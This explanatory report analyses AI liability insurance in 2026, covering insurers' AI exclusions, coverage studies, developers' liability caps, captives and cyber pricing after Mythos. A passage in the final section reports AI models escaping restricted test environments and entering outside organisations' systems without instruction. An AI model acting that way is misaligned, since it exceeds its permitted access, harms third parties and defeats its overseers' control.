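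According to Allen's account of the original article, the approval rate applies to requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, but his list of key judgments omits that restriction. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which also relays the article, names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers as applicants and says that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests. A high approval rate shows that regulators rarely block these requests, but it doesn't measure how many customers have lost cover.

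A later count is larger but has the same limitation. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, searched state filings up to July 31, 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia. There had been none in mid-2025. About 97% of the records concerned types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly buy, and 2,369 were already in force.

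Those are state-level records, so an insurer that files one form in 40 states presumably adds at least 40 to the total. "In force" means that the insurer may use the form in that state, not that any policy there contains it. The trade press has confused the two. In September, Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, cited the same 2,369 records under a headline about commercial general liability (CGL) policies. The number of policies could be far lower than 2,369, or far higher, since a single filing can apply to thousands of customers.

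An insurer can file an exclusion without applying it, as AIG has done. The company told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which cites the *Financial Times*. But AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion, according to CSIS. The filing cost little and gave AIG the option to apply the exclusion quickly later.

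Other insurers may use exclusions sooner. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, that the surge in filings probably comes before a surge in use. She said nobody will know how widely insurers use the exclusions until renewals come in. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurance firm Testudo, predicted in 2025 that 95% of insurers would adopt ISO's exclusions immediately. AIG's decision doesn't fit that forecast, and Lewin-Smith had a reason to expect a large gap in coverage because Testudo sells cover to firms that lose it elsewhere.

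### Insurers that exclude, cover or stay silent

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, examined the filings, state laws, federal lawsuit records and databases of AI incidents for *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published on September 16, 2026. According to Hinton, they sorted insurers into three groups.

Some insurers exclude AI losses, using ISO's forms or wording such as Berkley's. Others, including Munich Re, AXA XL, Coalition and several specialist start-ups, explicitly cover some of them. The largest group neither excludes AI losses nor explicitly covers them. An insurer's approach can also vary by policy, for example by excluding AI from general liability while covering it under cyber insurance.

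Romanosky and Robinson used filings in the admitted market to identify the insurers that exclude AI, but they inferred the silent group by elimination. An insurer that excludes AI only from its surplus lines policies could therefore look silent. An insurer could also appear to exclude AI because it filed an exclusion, even if it never attaches that exclusion to a policy. RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted ISO's exclusions.

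A policy that does not mention AI may still cover AI losses, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) lists examples. If an AI logistics platform fails and disrupts a company's supplies, the company's cyber or property policy may pay for the lost business. If investors sue because managers exaggerated what the company's AI could do, the directors and officers policy may cover the claim. Romanosky and Robinson conclude that when a policy does not mention AI, payment remains possible but a dispute is more likely.

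Customers with silent cover may be paying nothing extra for it. CSIS quotes a February 2026 finding by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Because insurers haven't charged for these risks, they have a reason to exclude them once claims start to arrive.

Few of the lawsuits recorded so far resemble the contractor's. Hinton reports that 150 of the 249 generative AI lawsuits in the database RAND examined concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. Of the 713 public generative AI incidents in a second database, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. Neither database measures insured losses. But the lawsuits suggest that many firms could lose general liability cover for AI without noticing for some time, because most of the litigation is not yet about harm caused by firms that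 merely use AI.

According to CSIS, a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, and co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, meaning it falls under policies that do not mention agents. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as making payments or changing software. AIUC sells explicit cover for agents, so it gains if customers and insurers worry about silent exposure. The figure doesn't measure how far exclusions have spread, because insurers are no longer exposed to losses they have excluded.

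The CSIS paper also relies on a Geneva Association table showing whether eight types of business insurance cover 14 AI risks, including bodily injury, discrimination, patent infringement and product recall. Allen calls the table a picture of the retreat and counts 112 combinations of risk and insurance type. Cover is available for 13 of them, limited for 9 and excluded for 90.

The Geneva Association's table is a poor measure of insurers' retreat. It was adapted from a 2023 document by the broker Aon, so it predates ISO's exclusions and cannot show what changed in 2026. Its third category is also milder than "excluded" suggests, since the full label is "Excluded, unless customised contingent liability added". Most of the cells pair a risk with a policy that was never meant to cover it, such as product recall with employment liability insurance. Even if each of the 14 risks were fully covered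 by exactly one of the eight types of policy, 98 of the 112 cells, or 88%, would still show no cover.

An AI risk that one type of policy doesn't cover may be covered by another. Allen read product and general liability policies as covering bodily injury and physical damage from AI, cyber policies as covering privacy breaches, and employment policies as covering discrimination by hiring tools. Some other risks had no cover under any of the eight policy types. ISO's broadest form removes the general liability cover for bodily injury and property damage that the older table showed.

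### A map of what insurers claim

Leung and colleagues made a more detailed map in June 2026. They compared 55 AI threats, from false outputs and stolen data to rogue agents, with 26 insurance items: 14 products or endorsements that cover AI by name, six older types of policy, and six exclusions or expected exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using AI models to help find sources and check consistency. They discussed disagreements and generally settled any that remained in favour of the weaker claim.

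Of the 461 combinations of product and threat that could be classified, 243 (53%) were coded as explicitly covered, 127 (28%) as silent and 91 (20%) as excluded. In the other 969, the product had nothing to do with the threat or the public evidence was too thin.

These percentages describe what insurers say in public. If a product page named "hallucination" (false AI output presented as fact), the coders marked it as covered even if they had not seen the policy. The policy might have a low limit, a high retention or a condition that rules out most claims. Leung and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound. A study of payouts would need signed policies and records of which claims insurers paid, reduced or refused.

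The choice of products also affected the result, because more than half of the 26 items were AI covers. Each item counted once regardless of how many customers it had, so a start-up's policy carried as much weight as cyber insurance from the largest companies. The 53% therefore does not show that most AI risk is insured, or that coverage is growing.

Leung and colleagues coded ISO's forms as excluding only three of the 55 threats, compared with 39 for Berkley's professional and management liability exclusion and 33 for a separate group of exclusions for architects, engineers and other design professionals. For ISO, they counted only the threats that its public wording directly captured, and they warn that a broad reading of "arising out of" could exclude many more.

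The map is more useful for showing which risks insurers want to cover. Insurers said eight products covered hallucination, but none covered losses from employees using AI tools without permission. Leung and colleagues conclude that insurers are sorting AI risks by type, which fits Abraham and Sharkey's advice not to treat AI as a single risk. But no product covered the combined losses across many insurers when a shared model fails. A customer might have its claim paid after such a failure, but no insurer could use these products to pass on the full accumulated losses.

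### What firms can buy instead

A firm whose general liability policy contains an exclusion may be able to buy some of the cover back. The table lists five sellers, combining details from CSIS, Leung and colleagues, and Hinton.

| Seller | What it covers | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Losses when an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard, sold as aiSure since 2018 | The insurer and customer must agree on a measurable accuracy or error rate |
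| Armilla | Liability for poor performance, false outputs and breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| AIUC | Liability for failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer, tied to an audit against AIUC's own standard |
| CFC | AI losses named in seven existing types of policy since June 2026 | Comes as part of those policies |
| Coalition | AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes | Narrower than general cover for faulty AI output |

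Unlike liability insurance, Munich Re's cover can pay for a financial loss even if nobody sues. For example, if a lender's policy sets an error threshold of 2% for an AI tool that screens mortgage applications, and the measured rate rises to 5%, the insurer can pay for the resulting loss. This suits tasks with a clear right answer. It would be harder to set a threshold for an agent that negotiates contracts, because people may disagree about what counts as an error.

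Studies differ on how much Coalition covers. RAND's researchers describe its 2024 endorsement as fairly narrow, while Leung and colleagues find that its AI cyber cover addresses 41 of the 55 threats, nearly as many as AIUC's 44. Coalition may have widened its cover between the versions they examined, but a gap would also be expected because Leung and colleagues counted threats from public descriptions. In December 2025 Coalition added an endorsement that helps firms respond to deepfakes. It may pay for the response, but whether a firm recovers money that an employee sent to a fraudster still depends on the wording of its crime insurance.

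Eligibility rules leave out some of the firms most likely to need replacement cover. In October 2024, AXA XL extended its cyber insurance to cover generative AI risks, but mainly for companies that develop or run their own models. The Geneva Association notes that the extension may not apply to firms that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. By contrast, Big I reported that Testudo planned to insure firms that use AI but not those that develop or modify it.

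Standalone AI policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand a year, according to PYMNTS. A shop that loses AI cover from a $2 million general liability policy might replace all of it, but a multinational with $500 million of liability cover could replace at most a tenth with one policy. If one model failed, 100 customers with $50 million limits could claim $5 billion in total, far more than a small specialist insurer could pay without large reinsurers.

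Romanosky and Robinson found no standalone AI policies among admitted-market filings, and in August Rosanes reported that no admitted product filled the gap. By contrast, separate cyber policies were already on sale when ISO dealt with cyber risk in its standard forms. Small firms do have some options. Leung and colleagues record that HSB, a Munich Re subsidiary, launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. But the market is tiny compared with the cover it might have to replace. The Geneva Association cites a Deloitte forecast that AI insurance worldwide could reach $4.7 billion by 2032, less than a third of the size US cyber insurance has already reached.

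### AI agents and the missing data

ISO confirmed on July 10, 2026 that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents, according to CSIS. Many agents run on models that write text or code, so an insurer could already argue that CG 40 47 applies to them. A separate form might settle cases where an agent did damage through an action, such as deleting a customer's records, rather than through something it wrote. It could also apply to kinds of policy that the existing forms don't.

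Big I's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* finds that cyber insurers still expect to cover AI-assisted fraud, while sweeping exclusions are appearing in management, professional and crime policies. But older cyber policies may not cover harm caused by AI agents, even without a new exclusion. Some cover the acts of a "user", and if that term means only an employee or contractor, the insurer may not have to pay for what a rogue agent does.

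Insurers can also retreat without excluding anything, by capping what they pay for AI losses. Allen reports that insurers are adding these caps, called sublimits, to cyber and professional liability policies. For example, a firm with a $10 million cyber policy might have only $500,000 of cover for AI losses after renewal. The firm would lose 95% of its protection against AI losses, but a count of filed exclusions would not include the change.

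Brokers, who buy insurance on behalf of large companies, are resisting the broadest AI exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October that a general AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for more nuance (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A month later, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers had not checked theirs. Both accounts could be right if large firms can negotiate exclusions away while small ones accept the standard terms.

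State regulators or the big brokers could settle much of this by comparing the policies that several thousand randomly chosen firms held in 2025 with those they held after their 2026 renewals. For each firm, they would record any AI exclusion, sublimit or explicit AI cover, along with the premium, the retention and any separate AI policy. They would need to weight the results by the amount of cover, since one exclusion at a hospital chain can matter more than a hundred at corner shops. The sample would have to include surplus lines policies, because state filings largely miss them.

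Suppose insurers had added an exclusion to the policies of 300 out of 1,000 sampled firms. Abraham and Sharkey's forecast would look sound if 250 of those firms had bought equivalent cover elsewhere at a modest price, but if only 20 had, Allen would be right that cover is shrinking. The filing counts are compatible with either result. Claims records would also show how often insurers used an exclusion to refuse a claim they would have paid a year earlier, which policies alone cannot show.

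## Who pays for AI losses that are not insured

When no insurer pays for an AI loss, who pays depends on contracts, lawsuits and bankruptcies. The large AI developers' standard contracts leave most of the loss with the deployer, the company that uses the model in its business. The deployer may pass the loss on to its own customers.

### From the developer to the customer

A hypothetical payroll company handles wages and taxes for 2,000 restaurants, each of which pays it $1,000 a year. The company pays an AI developer $200,000 a year for a model that prepares the tax filings. After an update, the model applies the wrong tax rate for several months, and each restaurant has to spend $5,000 on penalties and corrections, for a total loss of $10 million. The payroll company's professional liability insurer refuses to pay because it added an AI exclusion at the last renewal.

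The payroll company seeks compensation from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms, which CSIS quotes, limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event behind the claim. Anthropic and other developers have similar terms. The payroll company can therefore recover at most $200,000, or 2% of the loss.

The payroll company may get less. It would still have to show that the developer broke the contract. Gallagher Re finds that these contracts typically contain no performance warranties, which are promises that the model will work to a stated standard. The cap also depends on past payments, so if the company had signed up only three months before the failure, it could recover no more than the $50,000 it had paid.

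Progress in AI can make the cap even less useful. If a better model does the same work for $100,000 a year, the cap soon halves, but the possible loss is still $10 million. If the payroll company then lets the model move money as well as fill in forms, the possible loss grows without any increase in the cap.

How much the restaurants get back depends on their contracts with the payroll company and on how much money that company has. The table assumes the developer pays the full $200,000 and leaves out legal costs.

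| The payroll company's position | Developer pays | Payroll company pays | Restaurants bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its contracts have no cap, and a rich parent company covers its debts | $0.2 million | $9.8 million | Nothing |
| Its contracts have no cap, but it has only $3 million | $0.2 million | $3 million | $6.8 million |
| Its contracts cap its liability at twelve months of fees | $0.2 million | $1.8 million | $8 million |

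With the cap, each restaurant gets back its $1,000 fee and bears the other $4,000 of its loss. If there is no cap and no rich parent company, the payroll company goes bankrupt, and the restaurants could recover even less if a bank has first claim on its assets.

The developer's cap would also apply to an insurer that did cover the loss. After paying a claim, an insurer can usually sue whoever caused the loss, but it takes over only the rights its customer had, so it could recover no more than $200,000 from the developer. This gives the insurer another reason to exclude AI losses.

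### Why developers cap what they owe

Developers have a reasonable case for these terms. Allen accepts in the CSIS paper that a developer that can't price its own risk can hardly be expected to take on its customers' risk too. The deployer also decides what the model does and who checks its work. Twelve-month caps are common in ordinary software contracts, so they don't show that developers think AI is unusually dangerous.

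A liability cap protects the developer most when one fault hits many customers. If 1,000 companies like the payroll firm each lost $10 million, their losses would total $10 billion, but the developer would owe them at most $200 million. This is a weakness because only the developer can repair a fault in the model itself, yet it would bear at most 2% of the losses. It might also lose customers, but probably not many if its few rivals offer the same terms.

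Intellectual property claims are the main exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover a business customer's costs if, for example, a photographer sues the customer because an AI-generated advertisement copied a picture. Such disputes were common among the lawsuits that RAND examined. But the promise would not help the payroll company because, according to CSIS, it does not cover injury, discrimination, defamation, fraud, cyberattacks, regulatory penalties or harm from an AI system's autonomous actions.

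### What developers can insure

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025, citing people familiar with the policy, that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon. CSIS still relied on that figure in 2026. If OpenAI's contracts had no caps and the policy paid for this kind of claim, 30 customers with losses of $10 million each would use up the cover. If the contracts capped each customer's claim at $200,000, it would take 1,500 customers.

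Kalinich of Aon said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover AI model providers. By comparison, a single large company can buy several billion dollars of property insurance. Allen estimates that developers' exposure to lawsuits is roughly ten times the insurance they can get. That ratio is uncertain because plaintiffs often demand far more than they receive.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's reported cover, is firmer evidence because the company agreed to pay it. CSIS describes Anthropic as paying from its own balance sheet, while Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for it, so insurers may have paid part of the settlement. Either way, the settlement shows that a developer's legal bills can exceed its insurance. The dispute was about how Anthropic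 obtained and used books for training, so the settlement is not a guide to what a faulty model could cost.

Anthropic warns in its filing to sell shares to the public, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 26, 2026), that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could cause, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). The company adds that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

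Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later complain that nobody warned them, so a long list is weak evidence of danger. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues instead, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that the company plays down the danger to look like a normal business.

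The warning about insurance is more useful, because it comes from a buyer and matches what Kalinich said as a broker. Ortutay reports that Anthropic also tells investors its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. If that happened, an incident would become more likely just when insurers' loss records were least useful.

Sellers reports two other disclosures that bear on insurance. First, Anthropic's directors and officers cover is getting more expensive. This might reflect worries about AI, but companies that go public usually pay more for this cover anyway, because they gain shareholders who can sue. Second, Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities. If these include its promises to customers about copyright, one adverse ruling could be very expensive. A thousand customers with $2 million each in damages and legal costs could claim $2 billion from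 Anthropic. A cap of $200,000 per customer would limit the total to $200 million.

A developer that cannot insure a loss may still be able to pay it. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, so the copyright settlement is little more than 1% of its cash. Its shareholders could absorb many losses of that size. But the company has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times what it holds. A $100 billion disaster, the size Trout and colleagues consider, would take about three quarters of its cash if courts made it pay the full amount.

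### Why a captive does not spread the loss

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s, according to CSIS.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion liability, and its captive, an insurer it owns, charges it the expected loss of $10 million a year. If the liability arrives in the third year, the captive has collected only $30 million, and the developer must find the other $970 million. The developer could instead put the full $1 billion into the captive at the start. The money would then be ready when needed, but the developer would still bear the whole loss.

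A commercial insurer with 100 customers like this one would collect $1 billion a year in premiums. If their losses were independent, it would face one such claim a year on average, and the other 99 customers' premiums would help pay it. A captive has no other customers to share the cost. Allen calls it a "balance sheet partition" for this reason, and he notes that the insurance market would be no deeper if every leading developer had a captive.

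A captive can spread part of a loss by buying reinsurance. But reinsurers would worry about correlated losses just as other insurers do, so the captive might be able to pass on only the more ordinary claims. A shared insurer for developers could spread one company's loss among its rivals, though it would help much less if a single cause hit all of them.

Captives are popular for other reasons, including that owners can invest the premiums instead of handing them to an outside insurer. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel ‘Explosive’ Growth* (Naik, 2026) reports that more than 6,000 captives worldwide collect about $240 billion in premiums, nearly a fifth more than two years earlier. The credit rating firm AM Best says the roughly 150 American captives it rates have saved more than $8 billion over five years. Those years were mostly ordinary, so the savings do not show that a captive could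 survive a catastrophic year.

Michael Serricchio, who leads captive insurance in the US and Canada at the broker Marsh, expects "explosive growth" in captives for AI data centres. He is referring to the buildings' construction, property and liability risks, many of which are too large for traditional insurers to cover comfortably. Such growth would not mean that developers had found a way to pay for harm their models cause.

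### Large firms, small firms and injured people

CSIS finds that large deployers have less power to negotiate better terms than their size suggests. Only a handful of companies sell the most capable models, so large firms routinely accept liability terms that they would refuse from other suppliers. Even better terms might not help much. If the payroll company had persuaded the developer to raise the liability cap to five years of fees, it could have recovered $1 million, a tenth of its loss.

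Being large helps a company more when it has to pay the loss. A company that earns $1 billion a year in profit could easily absorb the payroll company's $9.8 million share, and it could fund a captive insurer or buy a specialist AI policy for larger losses. For the payroll company, which has $2 million a year in revenue, the same bill is nearly five years of revenue. Small British firms are in a similar position. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, found in December 2025 that most businesses face standard clauses that shift liability away from the large AI vendors, and that small and medium-sized firms are left with burdens that neither the developer nor the largest deployers will accept.

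Lucas reported that most customers have not checked their policies for AI exclusions, so many small firms may not realise that they carry this risk. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, but its findings on demand for AI cover do not show how many buyers knew what cover they already had. Insurers also cannot always tell whether a customer uses AI, and they collect little data about it, according to a mid-2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers there.

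A liability cap between a developer and a deployer does not bind an injured person who never agreed to it. Allen writes that consumers have no contractual recourse against developers, which is often true, but they may still be able to sue for negligence or over a defective product. For example, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI.

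The injured worker in the earlier warehouse example could therefore sue the developer of the chatbot that chose the wrong bolts. This option matters most if the contractor has lost its AI cover and cannot pay the $2 million. But the worker would have to prove that the developer was at fault or its product was defective, and that this caused the collapse. The developer could argue that the contractor should have had an engineer check the design. The restaurants would have an even harder case, because American courts often refuse to make a careless company pay for a stranger's purely financial losses.

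CSIS presents *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over alleged discrimination by hiring software, as a test of what happens when people sue the deployer and not the developer. But Workday sells the software to the employers who decide whom to hire, so the case is at least as much a test of whether people who say they were harmed can sue the supplier of an AI product instead of the firm that used it.

Injured people also have little say in how much risk a developer takes. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the prospectus says little about risks to everyone else and calls for a second document covering them. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests with those of people "materially affected" by what it does. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake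 can sue to enforce that duty. An injured person who can neither win a claim against the developer nor collect from the deployer has to rely on their own health or disability insurance, public benefits, or savings.

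## Whether sudden gains in AI capability change prices and cover

Insurers had reasons to avoid AI losses before 2026, including lawsuits and the caps on what developers owe. A capability jump could give them another by making them less sure of the odds of a large loss, even before anyone made a claim. Separately, paying for a large loss uses up capital that insurers need to sell cover. Researchers have studied both effects, which lead to different expectations about 2026, when AI advanced greatly but no AI disaster was big enough to drain insurers' capital.

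### Unknown odds and lost capital

In the late 1980s, the decision researchers Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther ran experiments in which professional actuaries and others priced insurance. They sometimes gave a firm figure for the chance of a loss and sometimes made clear that the figure was uncertain. People pricing as insurers set higher prices when it was uncertain, especially for unlikely losses. In a later survey by Kunreuther, Hogarth and a colleague, underwriters wanted roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as much for earthquake cover when both the chance and the size of the loss were uncertain. These prices were hypothetical, though, and in a real market a less worried competitor might take the business at a lower price.

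The reinsurer Gen Re doubts that insurers can handle this kind of uncertainty through price. In its example, an insurer sells cyber cover to 10,000 firms for $15,000 each, with a $2 million limit per firm, and collects $150 million a year. From its own records, it expects about 200 ordinary claims averaging $250,000, or $50 million in total. But 4,000 of the firms use the same AI coding assistant, and an attacker tampers with the model behind it. No insurer has a record of such an event, so nobody can calculate an expected loss. The insurer can calculate only the most it could owe those firms, $8 billion, or 53 times its annual premiums.

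Gen Re's answer is to change the policy wording. If each policy pays at most $100,000 for losses that come through shared software, the same event costs no more than $400 million, however likely it is. An insurer that has become less sure of the odds may therefore add a sublimit without changing its price, and a price index would not show the reduction in cover.

Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion piece from May, points out that risks have always appeared some time before they cause losses. Customers use that time to protect themselves, and insurers use it to work out a price. If AI shortens it, insurers have to set prices with less evidence.

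The economist Ralph Winter explained sudden rises in insurance prices differently. A disaster leaves insurers with less capital. They could raise more by selling shares, but investors demand a high return because they know less than managers about the claims still to come. Insurers instead rebuild their capital slowly from profits, and meanwhile sell less cover at higher prices. Winter found that US prices tended to rise when capital was low, although this pattern broke down in the 1980s. The economist Anne Gron found that US insurers' profit margins widened when their capital fell.

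Kenneth Froot and Paul O'Connell tried to separate the effects of lost capital and changed beliefs using US catastrophe reinsurance contracts from 1970 to 1994. After a hurricane, prices rose even on contracts that didn't cover places where hurricanes strike, and insurers bought less reinsurance. If reinsurers had only come to think hurricanes were more dangerous, prices should have risen mainly on contracts that did cover those places. Froot and O'Connell concluded that lost capital mattered more.

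An AI advance that causes no large loss can change insurers' beliefs but leaves their capital intact. If insurers' dislike of unknown odds matters more than lost capital, prices should rise or terms should tighten soon after a major advance. If lost capital matters more, little should happen until customers make very large claims.

### From a 0.4% chance to a 0.6% chance

Under some capital rules, a small change in an event's estimated probability can change the price of cover enormously. In the earlier example, one event costs each of an insurer's 1,000 customers $1 million, and capital costs 8% a year. If the event has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, it falls outside the 1-in-200 rule and the premium is only $4,000 a policy.

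When the event's probability is 0.6%, the capital rule applies, and the insurer now needs $994 million of capital, which costs about $79.5 million a year. The expected loss rises only to $6,000 a policy, but the premium rises to about $85,500, more than 21 times the earlier price.

Insurers cannot tell from loss records whether an event has a 0.4% or 0.6% annual chance, because the first happens about once in 250 years and the second about once in 167. News about what a new AI model can do might easily move an estimate that far. Greater uncertainty might too, since an insurer that used to estimate 0.4% and now finds 0.2% and 1% equally plausible has an average estimate of 0.6%.

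Other capital rules make this price jump more gradual. Swiss regulators use the average result across the worst 1% of years instead of a single cut-off. With the same figures, their method gives a premium of about $35,700 when the chance of the event is 0.4% and $53,500 when it is 0.6%, so both the chance and the premium rise by 50%. Many insurers also hold more capital than the rules require, or cap what they could lose from any one event. Their prices would move less abruptly than the 1-in-200 example implies, but would start from a higher level.

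### How one cause could reach many policyholders

Romanosky and Robinson's RAND study, as summarised by Hinton, describes several ways AI could cause correlated losses. In a universal attack, an attacker exploits the same weakness in many AI systems at once. Under common model dependency, a fault at one model developer or cloud provider spreads to every customer that relies on it. AI can also act as a force multiplier by making familiar attacks, such as fraudulent emails, more effective. A legal shock occurs when a court or regulator decides that something many companies already do with AI is unlawful.

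A capability jump would affect some of these routes sooner than others. A model that finds software flaws quickly could make attacks on thousands of firms cheaper within weeks of its release. Firms' dependence on a few models probably grows more slowly, as they hand those models more work. Gallagher Re warns that failures of widely used models can spread faster than traditional catastrophes (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*).

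Insurers that watch only for new AI abilities would miss legal shocks unrelated to any recent advance. Suppose a court ruled in 2028 that a popular kind of hiring software was discriminatory. Thousands of employers could face claims over decisions made years earlier, and their insurers would have set the premiums before anyone expected the ruling.

### Cyber prices after Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, 2026. Insurers were most likely to react in cyber insurance, because the model was so good at finding software flaws. The broker Marsh publishes a quarterly index of how much commercial insurance prices have changed from a year earlier. The table draws on reports of the index in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025* (2026), *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Extend Decline in Q2 2026* (2026) and Hemenway's *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in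 Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (2026). The cyber entries for early 2026 come from Dyson (2026), who interviewed insurers and brokers for S&P Global.

| Period | Cyber, worldwide | Cyber, US | All commercial insurance, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | Down 7% | Down 3% | Down 4% |
| January to March 2026 | Down | Nearly flat | Down 5% |
| April to June 2026 | Down 4% | Down 2% | Down 6% |
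| July to September 2026 | Down 4% | Flat | Down 5% |

Cyber insurance prices kept falling worldwide after Anthropic announced Mythos, though more slowly than in late 2025. In the US they stopped falling in the third quarter. Mythos may have contributed, but US prices were already close to flat in the first quarter, before the announcement. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* links the slowdown to shrinking profit margins after more than two years of price cuts, and those margins would have shrunk without any AI advance.

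On April 13, six days after the announcement, the cyber risk firm CyberCube suggested that insurers might have to rethink how they assess and model cyber risk, Insurance Times (2026) reported. CyberCube found that insurers were treating AI as something that worsens existing threats, not as a separate class of risk. This helps explain the calm, because an insurer that expects more of the same kinds of attack can wait for claims to rise before adjusting its prices.

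Two months later, the insurers Dyson interviewed were still mostly relaxed. David Warr of QBE said claims were becoming more frequent, but others considered prices adequate and claims manageable. Christopher Burgess of Markel said AI had so far mainly produced more convincing fraudulent emails and deepfakes. He had heard a lot of talk about criminals using AI agents to find flaws and trigger mass claims, but said "we haven't necessarily seen it so much yet." Tom Draper of Coalition thought insurers should respond to Mythos by scanning their customers' systems for weaknesses as thoroughly as attackers would. That would change how an insurer chooses customers, but it wouldn't appear in an average price.

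Terms also became more generous. Burgess described cyber cover as "broader than ever", and insurers were creating policies for small suppliers that lose income when a cyberattack shuts down a big customer. S&P Global Ratings notes that insurers have also extended cover to losses from cyber incidents at policyholders' suppliers. These extensions increase correlated risk, because many policyholders can depend on the same supplier. Gen Re recommends sublimits, which do nearly the opposite.

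However, insurers were more selective than the average prices suggest. S&P Global Ratings found that they were withdrawing, raising prices or tightening terms in unprofitable parts of the cyber market while competing for good customers elsewhere. A firm with weak security could therefore lose cover even in a year when the average price fell.

Mythos is also a weaker test than its publicity implies. Anthropic restricted access to the model from the start. According to *Mythos Myths* (Sclafane, 2026), the US government ordered the company in June to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Few criminals can therefore have used the model. An insurer could believe everything Anthropic said about it and still expect claims to change little before its customers' policies came up for renewal.

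### The incidents from July to December

The events of July should have worried insurers more, because AI systems actually broke into other organisations. *AI威脅驟增十倍？* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, recounts that an OpenAI model under test escaped its restricted environment and entered another company's systems, and that Anthropic has disclosed that its models entered three outside organisations during tests. Neither company had instructed its models to attack these targets, so the incidents also raised the question of whether cyber policies cover rogue agents.

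The index shows at most a faint sign of a reaction. Hemenway reports that between July and September, Marsh saw insurers look more closely at cyber risks from AI, shared suppliers, privacy breaches and ransomware, which can come before higher prices. But insurers also became more careful about natural catastrophes and management liability, and Hemenway does not mention the July incidents.

By September, the press was reporting that cyber insurance prices were falling despite warnings about AI attacks. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reported that the credit rating firm Moody's also saw cyber losses gradually appearing in property and liability policies that insurers had never priced for them. In October, Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said that AI had increased cyber risk tenfold, but *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers,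 2026) found that such warnings had not yet affected insurers' prices. Dimon was giving a bank's view of the threat, not a measured increase in losses. If insurers had expected ten times as many claims, they could not have kept cutting prices for long.

吳 reports that Evan Greenberg, chief executive of the insurer Chubb, was concerned that policy terms and prices might not adequately reflect AI risks, and that some insurers had begun to cap what they pay for AI losses. 吳 also suggests that prices were falling because insurers based them mainly on past claims. Pricing this way would delay any response to a capability jump, even if insurers took the danger seriously.

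Also in October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. One flaw in such common software could expose thousands of insured firms on the same day. By late October there were no reports of mass attacks. Any effect on prices would appear in Marsh's figures for the last quarter of 2026, which are not yet out.

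On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, are not affected. Insurers have not had time to change their prices in response.

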